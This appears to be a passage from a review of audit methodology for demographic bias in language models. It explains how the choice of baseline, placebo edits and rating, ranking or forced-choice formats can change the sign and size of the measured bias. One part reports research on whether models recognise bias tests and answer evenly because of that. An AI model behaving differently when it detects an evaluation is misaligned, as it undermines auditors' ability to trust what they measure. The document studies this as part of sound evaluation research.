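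A declined assessment looks neutral, and many audits leave such answers out. This can change the sign of the result. In the configuration with the widest gap, the model declined to assess 46% of Black reporters and 9% of White ones. Among the reporters that models did assess, Black reporters received slightly more trust. If $\pi$ is the share of declined assessments and $d$ is the average trust in the remaining sessions, a reporter's overall reliability is

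$$(1-\pi)\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi$$

In an illustrative example, $d$ is 0.72 for Black reporters and 0.70 for White reporters when the auditor drops the declined cases, so the model appears to favour Black reporters by 0.02. When the auditor includes those cases, the values fall to 0.62 and 0.68, so the model gives Black reporters' information less weight overall.

### Who the default resembles

Researchers have also tried to find out which identity a model defaults to when a prompt gives no demographic information. Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, had five fairly small models play one person replying to another in 100 social situations, such as a supervisor answering an employee's request. For each situation, they collected a reply to a prompt with no demographic information, then replies to prompts that gave both people an identity. They measured the cosine distance (1 minus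 the cosine similarity) between each of the later replies and the first.

The table shows which identity the model was playing when its reply was closest to the no-demographics one.

| Attribute | Closest identity | Models that agree, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | Able-bodied | 5 |
| Age | Middle-aged | 4 |
| Nationality | Native-born | 4 |
| Religion | Atheist | 4 |
| Race | Caucasian | 3 |
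| Politics | Centrist | 3 |
| Appearance | Average-looking | 3 |
| Gender | Male or female | 2 each |

Tan and Lee conclude that models tend towards a default person who is a middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, Caucasian, atheist man with centrist views. The evidence that this person is a man is weak for the speaker, since two models were closest to a male speaker and two to a female one. It is stronger for the person being spoken to, who was male in the closest pairing for all four of those models.

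A short distance may also occur because the added word carries little information. "Average-looking", "centrist" and "able-bodied" say little about a person, so adding them may barely change a model's reply even if the original reply didn't default to any particular kind of person. This explanation is less convincing for "Caucasian", but only three models agreed on that word.

A group's distance from the default doesn't measure whether it is treated better or worse. Tan and Lee had another model judge whether each reply was more helpful, honest and harmless than the reply with no demographics specified. Among the religious groups, replies by atheist characters did worst in all five models, although atheists were closest to the default in four. Among the age groups, middle-aged characters were also closest to the default in four models, but their replies did best in three.

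Two conditions can be equally far from the baseline and still differ from each other. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models to rank four cases by priority in scenarios such as organ transplants. They stated the user's identity either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which contains instructions from the company running the service. The two placements moved the rankings away from the no-demographics baseline by broadly similar amounts, but the rankings also differed between the placements.

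If the baseline ranking is A, B, C, D, one placement might produce B, A, C, D and the other A, B, D, C. Each of these rankings differs from the baseline by one swap, but they differ from each other by two. An auditor who compared each placement only with the baseline would conclude that placement made no difference.

Image generators make the default person visible. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) prompted Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures, using four phrases that most people would consider interchangeable. Each generator produced 400 pictures per phrase, and face-analysis software estimated the gender and race of the person shown. The software classified about 96% of the people from Gemini and 97% of those from GPT Image as White.

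The two generators had opposite defaults for gender, however. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the software classified as men.

| Phrase in the prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| "an individual" | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| "a person" | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| "someone" | 27.5 | 0.5 |
| All four phrases | 70.6 | 6.3 |

Gemini's results do not fit the male default that Bailey and colleagues found in web text, so researchers cannot predict a generator's default from written language alone. GPT Image's default also depends on which gender-neutral phrase is in the prompt, so the choice of baseline phrase changes the measured bias. If half of GPT Image's pictures of lawyers showed women, its bias score for women would be +49 percentage points relative to "a human being" and -22.5 relative to "someone".

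Software labels for gender and race are imperfect, but differences this large are unlikely to come from labeling errors. Averaging the two generators would hide these differences, since women make up 61.5% of all the pictures combined.

### Comparing a neutral version with gendered ones

Some audits include a neutral version alongside versions for each gender, so readers can see what the neutral one resembles. For *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, Liu, Yu and Liu (2026) wrote scenarios in Chinese in which two people propose different decisions, each favouring a different value, such as security or independence. A model has to support one of the decisions. Each scenario has five versions: a baseline with no gender stated, two men, two women, and a man and a woman in either arrangement. The researchers measured how often a model's choice changed between versions, averaged over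 seven models.

| Versions compared | Choices that changed |
|---|---|
| No gender and two men | 5.96% |
| No gender and two women | 6.38% |
| Two men and two women | 5.01% |
| A man and a woman, swapped | 8.12% |

The first figure is nearly as high as the second. It should be close to zero if the models read people of unstated gender as men, so there is little sign of a male default here. Stating any gender changed slightly more choices than switching from two men to two women.

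Because each choice has only two options, these figures also show how often the neutral version is the odd one out. Whenever the three versions do not all agree, exactly one of them differs from the other two. The neutral version is the one that differs in

$$\frac{5.96 + 6.38 - 5.01}{2} \approx 3.7\%$$

of cases, compared with about 2.3% for two men and 2.7% for two women. In those 3.7% of cases, the model's neutral answer matches neither same-gender version. It might be assuming a man and a woman, or it might be reacting to the change of wording.

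These percentages don't show a direction, but swapping the man and the woman does. When the swap changed a model's choice, all seven models favored whichever proposal came from the woman, in 69% to 99% of those cases. The effect was much smaller across all the mixed-gender scenarios, where the models chose the woman's proposal 51.8% to 54.6% of the time. Because this compares women directly with men, it does not show whether the models gave women's proposals extra support or men's proposals less. Liu and colleagues would need the direction of the changes from the neutral version to answer that.

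Mixing the two types of comparison in one study makes the signs harder to interpret. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models rate the urgency of emergency calls from 1 (no police response needed) to 5 (immediate specialised response). For religion, they subtracted a neutral call's rating from that of the same call with Muslim dress or a Muslim name added. For race, they compared calls about a "Black man" with calls that gave no race. For gender, they used no neutral call and subtracted the male version's rating from the female version's.

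A score of +0.3 for race would mean that the description raised the urgency rating. The same score for gender could arise in several ways, which the audit cannot distinguish. If the neutral rating were 3.0, the female version might get 3.3 and the male version 3.0, or they might get 3.0 and 2.7. Both could also be above the neutral rating, at 3.5 and 3.2.

The sizes of the scores are not directly comparable for the same reason. The average absolute score was 0.193 for religion, 0.117 for gender and 0.082 for race. If the female version were 0.1 above neutral and the male version 0.1 below, the gender score would be 0.2, twice the distance of either version from neutral. If both were 0.1 above neutral, the gender score would be 0.

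The meaning of a difference's sign also depends on whether the person described is the victim or the suspect. In calls from someone who had been followed home, the English urgency ratings were 0.267 higher on average when the victim was a woman than when the victim was a man. They were 0.220 lower when the caller described the follower as Black than when the caller did not mention race. Greater urgency helps a victim, but for a suspect it means that police arrive sooner. Lower urgency when the suspect is Black is therefore worse for the caller but not obviously a penalty for the suspect.

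Guey and colleagues note that this result goes against the stereotype of Black men as threatening. But there was no version about a "White man", so it is unclear whether the models were reacting to "Black" or to any mention of race. The neutral call also leaves only race unmarked, since it still describes the follower as a man.

The neutral baseline still helped show that the same cue can have opposite effects in different situations. Signs of Muslim identity raised the average English rating by 0.385 when a man left a bag at a subway station but lowered it by 0.233 when a man loitered near a monument. The second result came mostly from a few models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rating fell by 1.667. For calls about violence in progress, such as a stabbing, the models nearly always gave the same rating regardless of how the person was described.

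### When the baseline is missing more than the attribute

Leaving out an attribute often means leaving out text, and a model may react to the missing text rather than the missing attribute. Chen and Xiao (2026) found this in *Beyond the Name*, a study of résumés with names and other identifying details already removed.

They started with 20 résumés for four professional occupations in Sydney and varied only a section called "Additional Information", which covered community involvement, activities and interests. Hints in this section, ranging from explicit to subtle, suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. A group-neutral version had filler text with no ethnic hints. Every résumé listed English as the only language, because earlier research had found that models infer ethnicity mainly from the languages listed.

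The nine open-weight models in the study could still often identify the ethnic background, naming the intended group 75.7% of the time on average. They were always right with explicit hints, while with subtle ones their success ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%. So the résumés carried information about ethnicity, and the remaining question was whether it affected the models' judgments.

Chen and Xiao paired each version with a baseline résumé that left out the whole section and asked the models which candidate was better, showing each pair in both orders. When the models had to pick one, every ethnic version won more than half the time.

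| Version | Wins against the résumé without the section | Relative to an even split | Relative to the filler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ethnic version | 58.8% | +8.8 | -6.0 |
| Highest ethnic version | 63.4% | +13.4 | -1.4 |
| Group-neutral filler | 64.8% | +14.8 | 0 |

The models seem to favour every ethnic background, including Anglo, when the baseline is the résumé without the section. But résumés with filler text, which has no ethnic content, scored even higher. Chen and Xiao conclude that the models simply prefer a more complete résumé. When the filler version is the baseline, the difference becomes negative for every ethnic background. These differences are weak evidence of a penalty, because each of the 20 résumés had only one filler version and the smallest gap is 1.4 points.

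The choice of opponent also changed the apparent size of the bias. The win rates in the table differ by at most 4.6 points between ethnic groups, so the lowest is still 93% of the highest. But when the models had to choose between a minority version and an Anglo version, the minority selection rate fell to 39% of the Anglo rate. In a hiring audit, this would be far below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule.

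Almost all of the apparent disadvantage for minority candidates came from forcing the models to choose. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of comparisons as ties, and the disadvantage disappeared. When they forbade ties, the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first. This tendency should cancel out if each pair appears in both orders, so a small preference based on the text probably also contributed to the 0.39.

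Ties could hide a slight preference, but the models' direct ratings suggest that any preference is tiny. When the models scored each résumé on its own from 0 to 100, any shared difference between minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points. Most models also shortlisted every candidate, so there were no differences in shortlisting to measure. Chen and Xiao caution that these tests may not detect very faint effects.

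An auditor who removes a section to create a neutral baseline therefore needs to replace it with one of similar length, detail and relevance to the job. For instance, if the ethnic version mentions volunteering at a Vietnamese community centre, the baseline could mention the same work at a local community centre. The two versions would then differ mainly in the ethnic hint, though "local" could still suggest an Anglo applicant to a model that treats Anglo Australians as the default.

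## Harmless rewording as the baseline

Language models often change their answers when a prompt's wording changes, even if its length and detail stay the same. An auditor who swaps a patient's gender and expects no answers to change will therefore find apparent bias in almost any model. A more informative baseline is a placebo edit, which changes a similar amount of text but should not affect the answer.

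In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on 919 multiple-choice questions about medical diagnoses, leaving out questions where the patient's gender mattered clinically. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the model's answers, but rewording one sentence and keeping the gender the same changed 14.1%. The effect of gender is therefore 14.9 percentage points if the baseline is no change, but if the baseline is the rewording, the effect is 0.8 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

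A larger model changed fewer answers in both conditions, 7.4% for gender swaps and 6.0% for rewording (p = 0.038), but the gap between the two was wider. This is modest evidence that the larger model reacts to gender itself.

### One attribute, many wordings

Statisticians met the same problem in medicine. In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (2011), VanderWeele and Hernan use the example of surgery that different surgeons could perform. Let $Y(a,k)$ be a patient's outcome under treatment $a$ when version $k$ of it is used, such as surgery by surgeon $k$. The treatment has a single effect on that patient only if the version makes no difference:

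$$Y(a,k) = Y(a,k') \quad \text{for all versions } k \text{ and } k'$$

If some surgeons are more skilled than others, this condition fails, and "the effect of surgery" is undefined until someone specifies the surgeon or averages over surgeons. The average is often more useful, for instance to a patient who cannot choose their surgeon.

In an audit, the attribute is the treatment and each way of wording it is a version of that treatment. The auditor has to choose how to weight the versions, and that choice can change the sign of the measured effect. For example, a prompt can show that an applicant is a woman by calling her "female" or by giving her a woman's name. Suppose "female" raises a model's score by 3 points compared with "male", while a woman's name lowers it by 2 points compared with a man's. With equal weights, the average effect of being a woman is +0.5 points. If 80% of real applications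 show gender only through a name, weights that match those applications give an average of -1 point.

Studies of how people react to texts involve a similar choice. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) defines the effect of one feature of a text as an average over the other features, using a distribution the analyst picks. Other researchers assume that the versions don't matter. *The Confounder Trap* (2026), for example, assumes "no hidden versions of treatment."

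That assumption is risky for language models. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling the user's race through a first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some of these signals made the model look more favourable to Black users than to White users, and others made it look less favourable.

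Tonneau and colleagues also measured how far each signal shifted the answer to each prompt, compared with the same prompt without a signal. When Black and White users had the same type of signal, their shifts had an average correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. For users of the same race with different types of signal, the correlation was only 0.66. The shifts therefore depended more on the type of signal than on the race it conveyed. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also reports that models showed more bias when the prompt labelled someone a dialect speaker than when the person's text was in dialect.

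Yang and colleagues test whether a set of edits to an attribute changes the model's output more, on average, than harmless edits do, instead of looking for one correct wording. The result applies to the wordings they tested, so stating gender differently could change it.

### Matching the placebo to the edit

The measured effect of gender depends on how much text the placebo edit changes. Yang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether patients could manage their condition at home, then paraphrased part of the text. As the paraphrased share of tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) rose from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14%. Rewriting too much text in the placebo can therefore hide a real effect of gender, and rewriting too little can make ordinary sensitivity to wording look like bias.

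To prevent this, they measured the share of tokens that each edit changed and gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts per case to write a paraphrase that changed the same share, to within half a percentage point. In one 58-token message about arm pain, the gender swap changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, turning a "somewhat" intense ache into a "fairly" intense one. For gender edits, 196 of 200 paraphrases met the target.

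This baseline controls for how much text changes but not for how much the changed words matter. The word "fairly" describes a symptom, so it could reasonably affect a medical decision more than the patient's gender does.

They also tried a simpler placebo, adding an irrelevant sentence such as "A family member came with me to the appointment" before the original text. Separately, they sampled the model's answers to the unchanged prompt repeatedly to see how much they vary by chance.

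Their main test uses three versions of each case: the original $p_i$, the version with the attribute edited $p_i'$, and the paraphrase $p_i''$. For each version, they recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers. They then calculated

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two sets of probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical. If the average of $\Delta_i$ is significantly above zero, the edit changed the model's probabilities more than the paraphrase did. Comparing probabilities also detects changes that leave the answer the same, such as a fall from 95% to 85% in the probability of "yes". In simulations, this test reliably detected moderate effects that a count of changed answers usually missed.

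Yang and colleagues checked that the method could detect an effect that was certain to exist. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller of two Llama models and 96% for the larger, far more often than after a paraphrase. Making the patient one year older had little or no effect on the answer beyond that of a paraphrase.

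### Earlier findings against the new baseline

Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a set of medical cases published in 2025 by Gourabathina and colleagues, who had concluded that changes to gender and writing style affected language models more than human experts. Yang's team used 100 cases with three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as tests. They changed the cases in four ways, by swapping the gender, removing it, making the writing more uncertain, or making it more colourful. The four changes, three questions, two models and five measures of change gave 120 tests.

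Only 5 of the 120 showed a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase. All five involved colourful writing and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

The choice of placebo strongly affected the results for style. The table shows, in percentage points, how many more answers changed after the edit than after each placebo.

| Edit and question | Model | Compared with paraphrase | Compared with fixed sentence |
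|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swap, manage at home | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | +2 |
| Colourful, manage at home | Llama-3.1-8B | +17 | +26 |
| Colourful, manage at home | Llama-3.1-70B | +2 | +10 |
| Uncertain, visit | Llama-3.1-70B | -10 | +2 |

In the last row, uncertain writing changed fewer answers than a paraphrase but more than the fixed sentence. The sign of this score therefore depends on whether the placebo is the paraphrase or the fixed sentence, although a difference of 2 points is only two cases.

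The style edits often changed more than half of the text, so a single added sentence was a poor match for them. For edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases changed enough text to meet the target. Because the rest changed too little, the significant results for colourful writing may be somewhat too large. Most of those paraphrases came close to the target, however, so Yang and colleagues doubt that the mismatch explains the effect.

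Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced more change than the chance variation seen in repeated sampling. Only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the change from paraphrasing. Part of this drop may be because the two tests used different statistics.

Yang and colleagues also re-examined Q-Pain, a test of racial bias in pain treatment that Logé and colleagues published in 2021. GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, gave significantly different probabilities of refusing treatment in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups. For 4 of those 5, paraphrasing the case also had a significant effect. This casts doubt on whether race caused those differences but does not rule it out, because a model can react to both race and wording.

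Their last re-analysis covered DiscrimEval, the set of 70 decisions that Tamkin and colleagues used to test Claude 2.0. On Llama-3.1-70B, describing the person as Black instead of White raised the log-odds of a favourable answer by 1.00 on average. But on both Llama models, none of the 14 comparisons with the 60-year-old White man showed significantly more change than the paraphrases did. This does not overturn the original result for Claude, which is a different model.

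### Why the amount of change does not show the direction

Paraphrases could match an average shift of 1.00 in one direction, which is a large effect, because the test measured only how far the answers moved. Suppose the description "Black" raises the log-odds by 1 in all 70 decisions, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in 35 decisions and lowers them by 1 in the other 35. The average absolute shift is 1 for both edits, so a test of distance could find no difference between them, even though the average signed shift is +1 for the description and 0 for the paraphrase.

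Yang and colleagues reported only distance tests for DiscrimEval. Their result is evidence that the demographic descriptions changed the Llama models' answers no more than rewording did, but it does not show whether the descriptions shifted the answers more consistently in one direction.

Counting changed answers has the same weakness. Suppose an auditor swaps the applicant's gender in $N$ loan applications. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the man, and $c$ the number in which it accepts only the woman. The share of changed answers, called the flip rate, and the net effect on women are

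$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{net effect} = \frac{c-b}{N}$$

With 100 pairs, a model with $b = 6$ and $c = 6$ has a flip rate of 12% and a net effect of 0. A model with $b = 10$ and $c = 2$ has the same flip rate, but its acceptance rate for women is 8 points lower than for men. If paraphrases also change 12% of answers, subtracting that baseline from the flip rate gives 0 for both models, which hides the second model's bias.

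A paraphrase keeps the applicant's gender the same, so its flip rate can only show how much change to expect from rewording. To find a direction, the auditor has to record which way each edit goes and which way the answer moves. Yang and colleagues did this with Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gender in the text. Their regression was

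$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

In this equation, $\Delta_i$ is the log-odds of "professor" for the swapped biography minus the log-odds for the paraphrased one. The variable $d_i$ is +1 for a swap from man to woman and -1 for the reverse, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation.

The estimate of $\beta$ was about -0.5 for both models, so presenting the same person as a woman made "professor" less likely. If the model gave "professor" a probability of 50% for a biography, the swap would lower it to 38%. Most biographies had probabilities far from 50%, so the swap rarely changed the answer. In the larger model, it changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

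The direction barely depended on the placebo. For the larger model, $\beta$ was -0.485 relative to the paraphrase and -0.488 relative to the fixed sentence. The design helps to explain this. With equal numbers of swaps each way, the regression gives

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\bar{\Delta}_{\text{to woman}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{to man}}}{2}$$

If the two averages are -0.6 and +0.4, the result is -0.5. A different placebo might add 0.2 to both, making them -0.4 and +0.6, but the result would still be -0.5. The placebo's own effect cancels as long as it is the same for men's and women's biographies.

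The baseline's effect does not cancel out when every edit goes in the same direction. In a second analysis of Q-Pain, Yang and colleagues always changed the patient from White to another race. A negative score means less willingness to give pain treatment. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the score for Asian patients was -0.110 relative to the paraphrase and +0.315 relative to the fixed sentence, but neither was significant with only 50 cases. For GPT-2 Large, the score was -0.087 and highly significant relative to the fixed sentence, but -0.004 and not significant relative to the paraphrase.

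Yang and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases can change meaning, especially in medicine, where a small change in wording can suggest a different diagnosis. When this happens, the baseline is too high, and a real effect may not exceed it. Their medical tests also used few cases. For both reasons, they do not treat a non-significant result as proof that a model is unbiased. The more sensitive measures need the model's answer probabilities, which the developers of some commercial models do not provide.

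### Reruns and same-gender names as controls

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, measured how often answers changed and in which direction. They made 9,346 counterfactual pairs from the emergency records of a Boston hospital, varying the patient's gender and first name within each pair, and had five models assign each case an urgency level. To measure direction, they divided the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level by the number in which the man did. A ratio above 1 means the model more often put women at a disadvantage.

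Google's Gemini 3 Flash was given 500 cases twice with identical text to measure chance variation. It gave a different level in 2 of 499 usable pairs, or 0.4%. A placebo edit that replaced the patient's name with another of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, changed 18.5% of Gemini's answers.

Swapping both gender and name changed 11.7% of Gemini's answers. That is 11.3 points more than the rerun but 6.8 points fewer than the name-only edit, so whether gender appears to have any extra effect depends on which control is used.

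But the name-only figure may be too high, because Young and Matthews ran that edit on a different cloud service from the main study and appear to have compared its answers with the original ones from the first service. Changing only the gender, also on the second service, altered 19.2% of answers, which is again more than changing gender and name together. Young and Matthews suggest that the model's answers are more stable when the name fits the gender, but a difference between the two services could produce the same pattern.

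The tests of DeepSeek-V3.1 avoided this problem because they all used one service. Editing only the name changed 9.9% of its answers, editing only the gender changed 11.0%, and editing both changed 12.0%. The combined edit therefore added only 2.1 points to the name-only baseline, but its changes put the woman at a disadvantage 2.15 times as often as the man, or about 82 times versus 38 in every 1,000 pairs. Among patients with chest pain, the counts were 91 and 10.

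Another part of the study can serve as a rerun baseline for all five models. Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both versions of each case to see whether this reduced bias. The versions differed only in name and gender, so the two texts should then have been identical, and any remaining changes in the models' output should be chance variation. Gemini's 0.5% fits this, as it is close to the 0.4% from the repeated cases.

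The last column below, calculated from the flip rates and ratios, shows how many more pairs per 1,000 disadvantage the woman than disadvantage the man.

| Model | Flip rate, gender and name swapped | Flip rate, details removed | Ratio, gender and name swapped | Net disadvantage to women per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | +17 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | +5 |
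| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | +44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | -5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | -18 |

DeepSeek had the strongest directional bias of the five models, but its flip rate did not show it. The rate for texts that differed in gender was within 0.1 points of the rate for identical texts, so an auditor who subtracted one from the other might conclude that the model ignores gender. The flips were evenly balanced when the texts were identical, with a ratio of 1.00, but went against women about twice as often as in their favor when the gender differed.

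Nemotron changed its answers more often when the details were missing. The missing age may have made its answers less stable, so 63.5% is probably too high a baseline for the full cases. Nemotron changed so many answers that a ratio of 0.92, which is close to even, still meant a net disadvantage to men of 18 per 1,000 pairs, about as large as Gemini's disadvantage to women.

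## Rival candidates, forced choices and the cut-off

Most of the audits described so far gave a model one application at a time, so the model could compare each application only with what it treated as a typical case. When a model ranks several applications together, each candidate's result also depends on the rivals, which makes them part of the baseline.

In the running example, the model accepts applications with Asian names most often, then Black names, then White names. Suppose it follows this order whenever it must choose between two otherwise identical applications. A Black-named applicant then always beats a White-named rival and always loses to an Asian-named one. Relative to an even split, the score for Black names is +50 points against White-named rivals and -50 against Asian-named rivals, although the acceptance rate for Black names is only 3 points from each of the other two.

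Ranks also have a fixed total. Four candidates share the ranks from 1 to 4, so one can move up only if another moves down. A ranking therefore can't show that a model is harsh on every group.

Ratings and rankings can show bias in opposite directions even when the model's underlying scores stay the same. Suppose a model scores five applications from 0 to 100, each under a Black name and a White name. The Black-named version scores 10 points higher on one application and 1 point lower on the other four. The Black-named versions then average 1.2 points higher but rank first in only one of the five pairs, because a ranking doesn't reflect the size of the gap. The directions can also differ because the model evaluates applicants differently when they are presented side by side.

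### Aid requests rated, ranked and funded

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) tested whether the format of an audit changes the direction of bias. The benchmark has 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, which Lukk wrote by hand to resemble real crowdfunding appeals. Names signalled the claimant's race and gender. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked bundles of two to five requests, and divided $10,000 among the claimants in each bundle.

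The table compares each group with White claimants. A positive number means higher priority.

| Group | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | No clear effect |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | -0.044 |
| Asian | +0.05 | -0.067 |

The reversal is statistically clear only for Asian claimants, since the 95% interval for the ranking effect for Hispanic claimants just includes zero. Both Asian effects are tiny, at one extra rating point in every 20 requests and one lost place in every 15 rankings.

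The ranking task did not allow ties, but some models gave them anyway. Lukk counted those answers as invalid. Treating them as zero differences instead changes the Asian gap only from 0.067 to 0.065, so the excluded ties do not explain the reversal.

Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. A transparent race bundle repeats one appeal under four names. A disguised bundle gives each name a different appeal, and the appeals rotate so that each race gets each appeal equally often. The median model gave everyone the same amount in 100% of the transparent race bundles but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121, which is about 5% of an even share of $2,500.

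This increase is weaker evidence of hidden bias than it may seem, because Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, which chance alone would push above zero. Chance can raise that average more in disguised bundles, where the appeals differ in ways that can justify unequal amounts. Absolute gaps also don't show the direction of any bias.

Lukk suggests that models may split the money equally because they recognise a bias test, because the prompt resembles tests in their training data, or because equal treatment is simply correct when the needs are identical. Lukk argues that the behaviour is specific to race and gender, since models rarely split the money equally when the appeals gave different causes for the need. But the cause of a need can be relevant to a funding decision, and models gave $469 more to people whose need had an outside cause than to people who had brought it on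 themselves. A better control would vary something irrelevant, such as a hobby.

Lukk lists eight earlier audits and proposes that differences in format explain why they contradict one another. Two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. However, the six audits with a clear direction all showed models one person at a time, so rival candidates cannot explain why those six disagree.

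One of the mixed audits, Nghiem et al. (2024), found the reverse of Lukk's pattern, though for gender. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B favored women when choosing from a set of candidates but gave women lower salaries when assessing them individually.

### The same test in hiring, lending and medicine

Vohra and Ravikiran looked for Lukk's reversal in decisions about job applications, loans and emergency patients. They sent 40,726 requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The models rated single applications, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked bundles of four, with ties allowed.

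None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance was significant after correction for multiple testing. They covered four group contrasts (three for race and one for gender) in three fields and three formats. In hiring, Black names had a rating advantage of 0.047 points, about half of Lukk's 0.090. Before correction, the interval of 0.002 to 0.092 just excludes zero. The advantage was 0.045 points in lending but only 0.003 in emergency medicine. A small rating advantage may therefore be real in some fields.

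In their main test, Vohra and Ravikiran found no sign that Black names did better in hiring ratings than in hiring rankings, though the interval was wide. They then added 600 ranking bundles, which let them rule out an effect of more than 0.052 positions in either direction for Black names in hiring.

That is smaller than the 0.067 positions Lukk reported, but Lukk's figure was for Asian claimants. Lukk found no clear ranking effect for Black claimants either. The intervals for Asian names were too wide to rule out a reversal as small as Lukk's. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's own appeals on their five models, Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions below White ones, close to the original result, but the interval runs from -0.173 to +0.044.

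The two studies also differ on ties. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested tied all four candidates in every bundle that repeated one application under names of different races, and in every bundle where the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. So these models do not reserve equal treatment for race and gender, whereas Lukk's comparison suggested that models do. The cause of the ties is still uncertain, because when asked what the request was for, the models described the hobby and neighbourhood bundles as bias tests as often as the race bundles (89% in both cases).

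Measuring whether a model recognises a test also requires a baseline. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered a list of possible purposes, the models identified 70% of disguised race bundles as fairness tests, but they also identified 74% of placebo bundles, which contained no racial contrast, as fairness tests. The 70% figure alone therefore does not show that the disguise failed. When the models had to describe the purpose in their own words, only 2% of answers about the disguised bundles mentioned fairness or bias.

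A candidate's place in the list mattered at least as much as race or gender. The first-listed candidate gained 0.11 positions (0.094 standard deviations), while the largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049, though the difference between these two effects could be due to chance. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the order, but an auditor who always listed the White candidate first would give White names an advantage larger than the Asian penalty in Lukk's study.

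They also found a false reversal in their own data. In one check, they reworded the hiring instructions and used a smaller set of applications. Black names then appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations below White names. But the method of assigning names had put more Black names on weak applications. With one of the new wordings, the average ratings were 3.01 for Black names and 3.43 for White names. With the original wording, the same applications had already averaged 2.96 and 3.39. The change due to the new wording is therefore

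$$(3.01 - 3.43) - (2.96 - 3.39) = +0.01$$

Comparing names on the same applications gave a difference of -0.01 standard deviations, and a new round with evenly distributed names gave +0.01. The apparent penalty came from comparing Black names on one set of applications with White names on a stronger set.

Together, the two studies suggest that names alone have little effect on how current models judge people, and that Black names, if they affect ratings at all, are more likely to raise them than lower them. The evidence for a reversal comes mainly from Asian claimants in one set of aid requests that had to be ranked without ties. It is unknown whether the ban on ties helped cause the reversal, because Vohra and Ravikiran changed the models, the applications and the rule on ties at once.

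### Yes-or-no questions and forced choices

Forced choices have much larger effects in other tests. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) converts existing bias tests into two formats. The isolated format asks about one person, for example whether a man should have priority for a kidney transplant. The comparative format asks whether the man or the woman should have priority, and the text gives no reason to prefer either.

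The measure of bias is the gap between a model's preference for one group and its preference for the other, from -100 to +100 points. For Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, the gap in decisions like the transplant was less than 1 point in the isolated format. In the comparative format it was 77 points in favour of women, so the model chose the woman about 89% of the time.

Part of this contrast comes from how the two formats turn preferences into numbers. If a model says yes to women with probability $p_w$ and to men with probability $p_m$, the isolated gap for a question is

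$$100 \times \frac{p_w - p_m}{p_w + p_m}$$

If the probabilities are 90% and 88%, the gap is about 1 point. If the same slight preference leads the model to pick the woman whenever it has to choose, the comparative gap is 100. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that direct comparison exposes hidden bias. Direct comparison does show how a model breaks a tie, which matters if an employer or hospital uses the model that way. But the jump from 1 to 77 does not mean the underlying preference grew 77-fold.

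The instructions also had a large effect. The 77-point gap came from prompts that told Llama to reason step by step, and it fell to 24 points when the model had to answer immediately. Telling the model to answer at random still left a gap of 72 points. When the text contained enough information to determine the correct answer, isolated and comparative questions gave nearly the same results.

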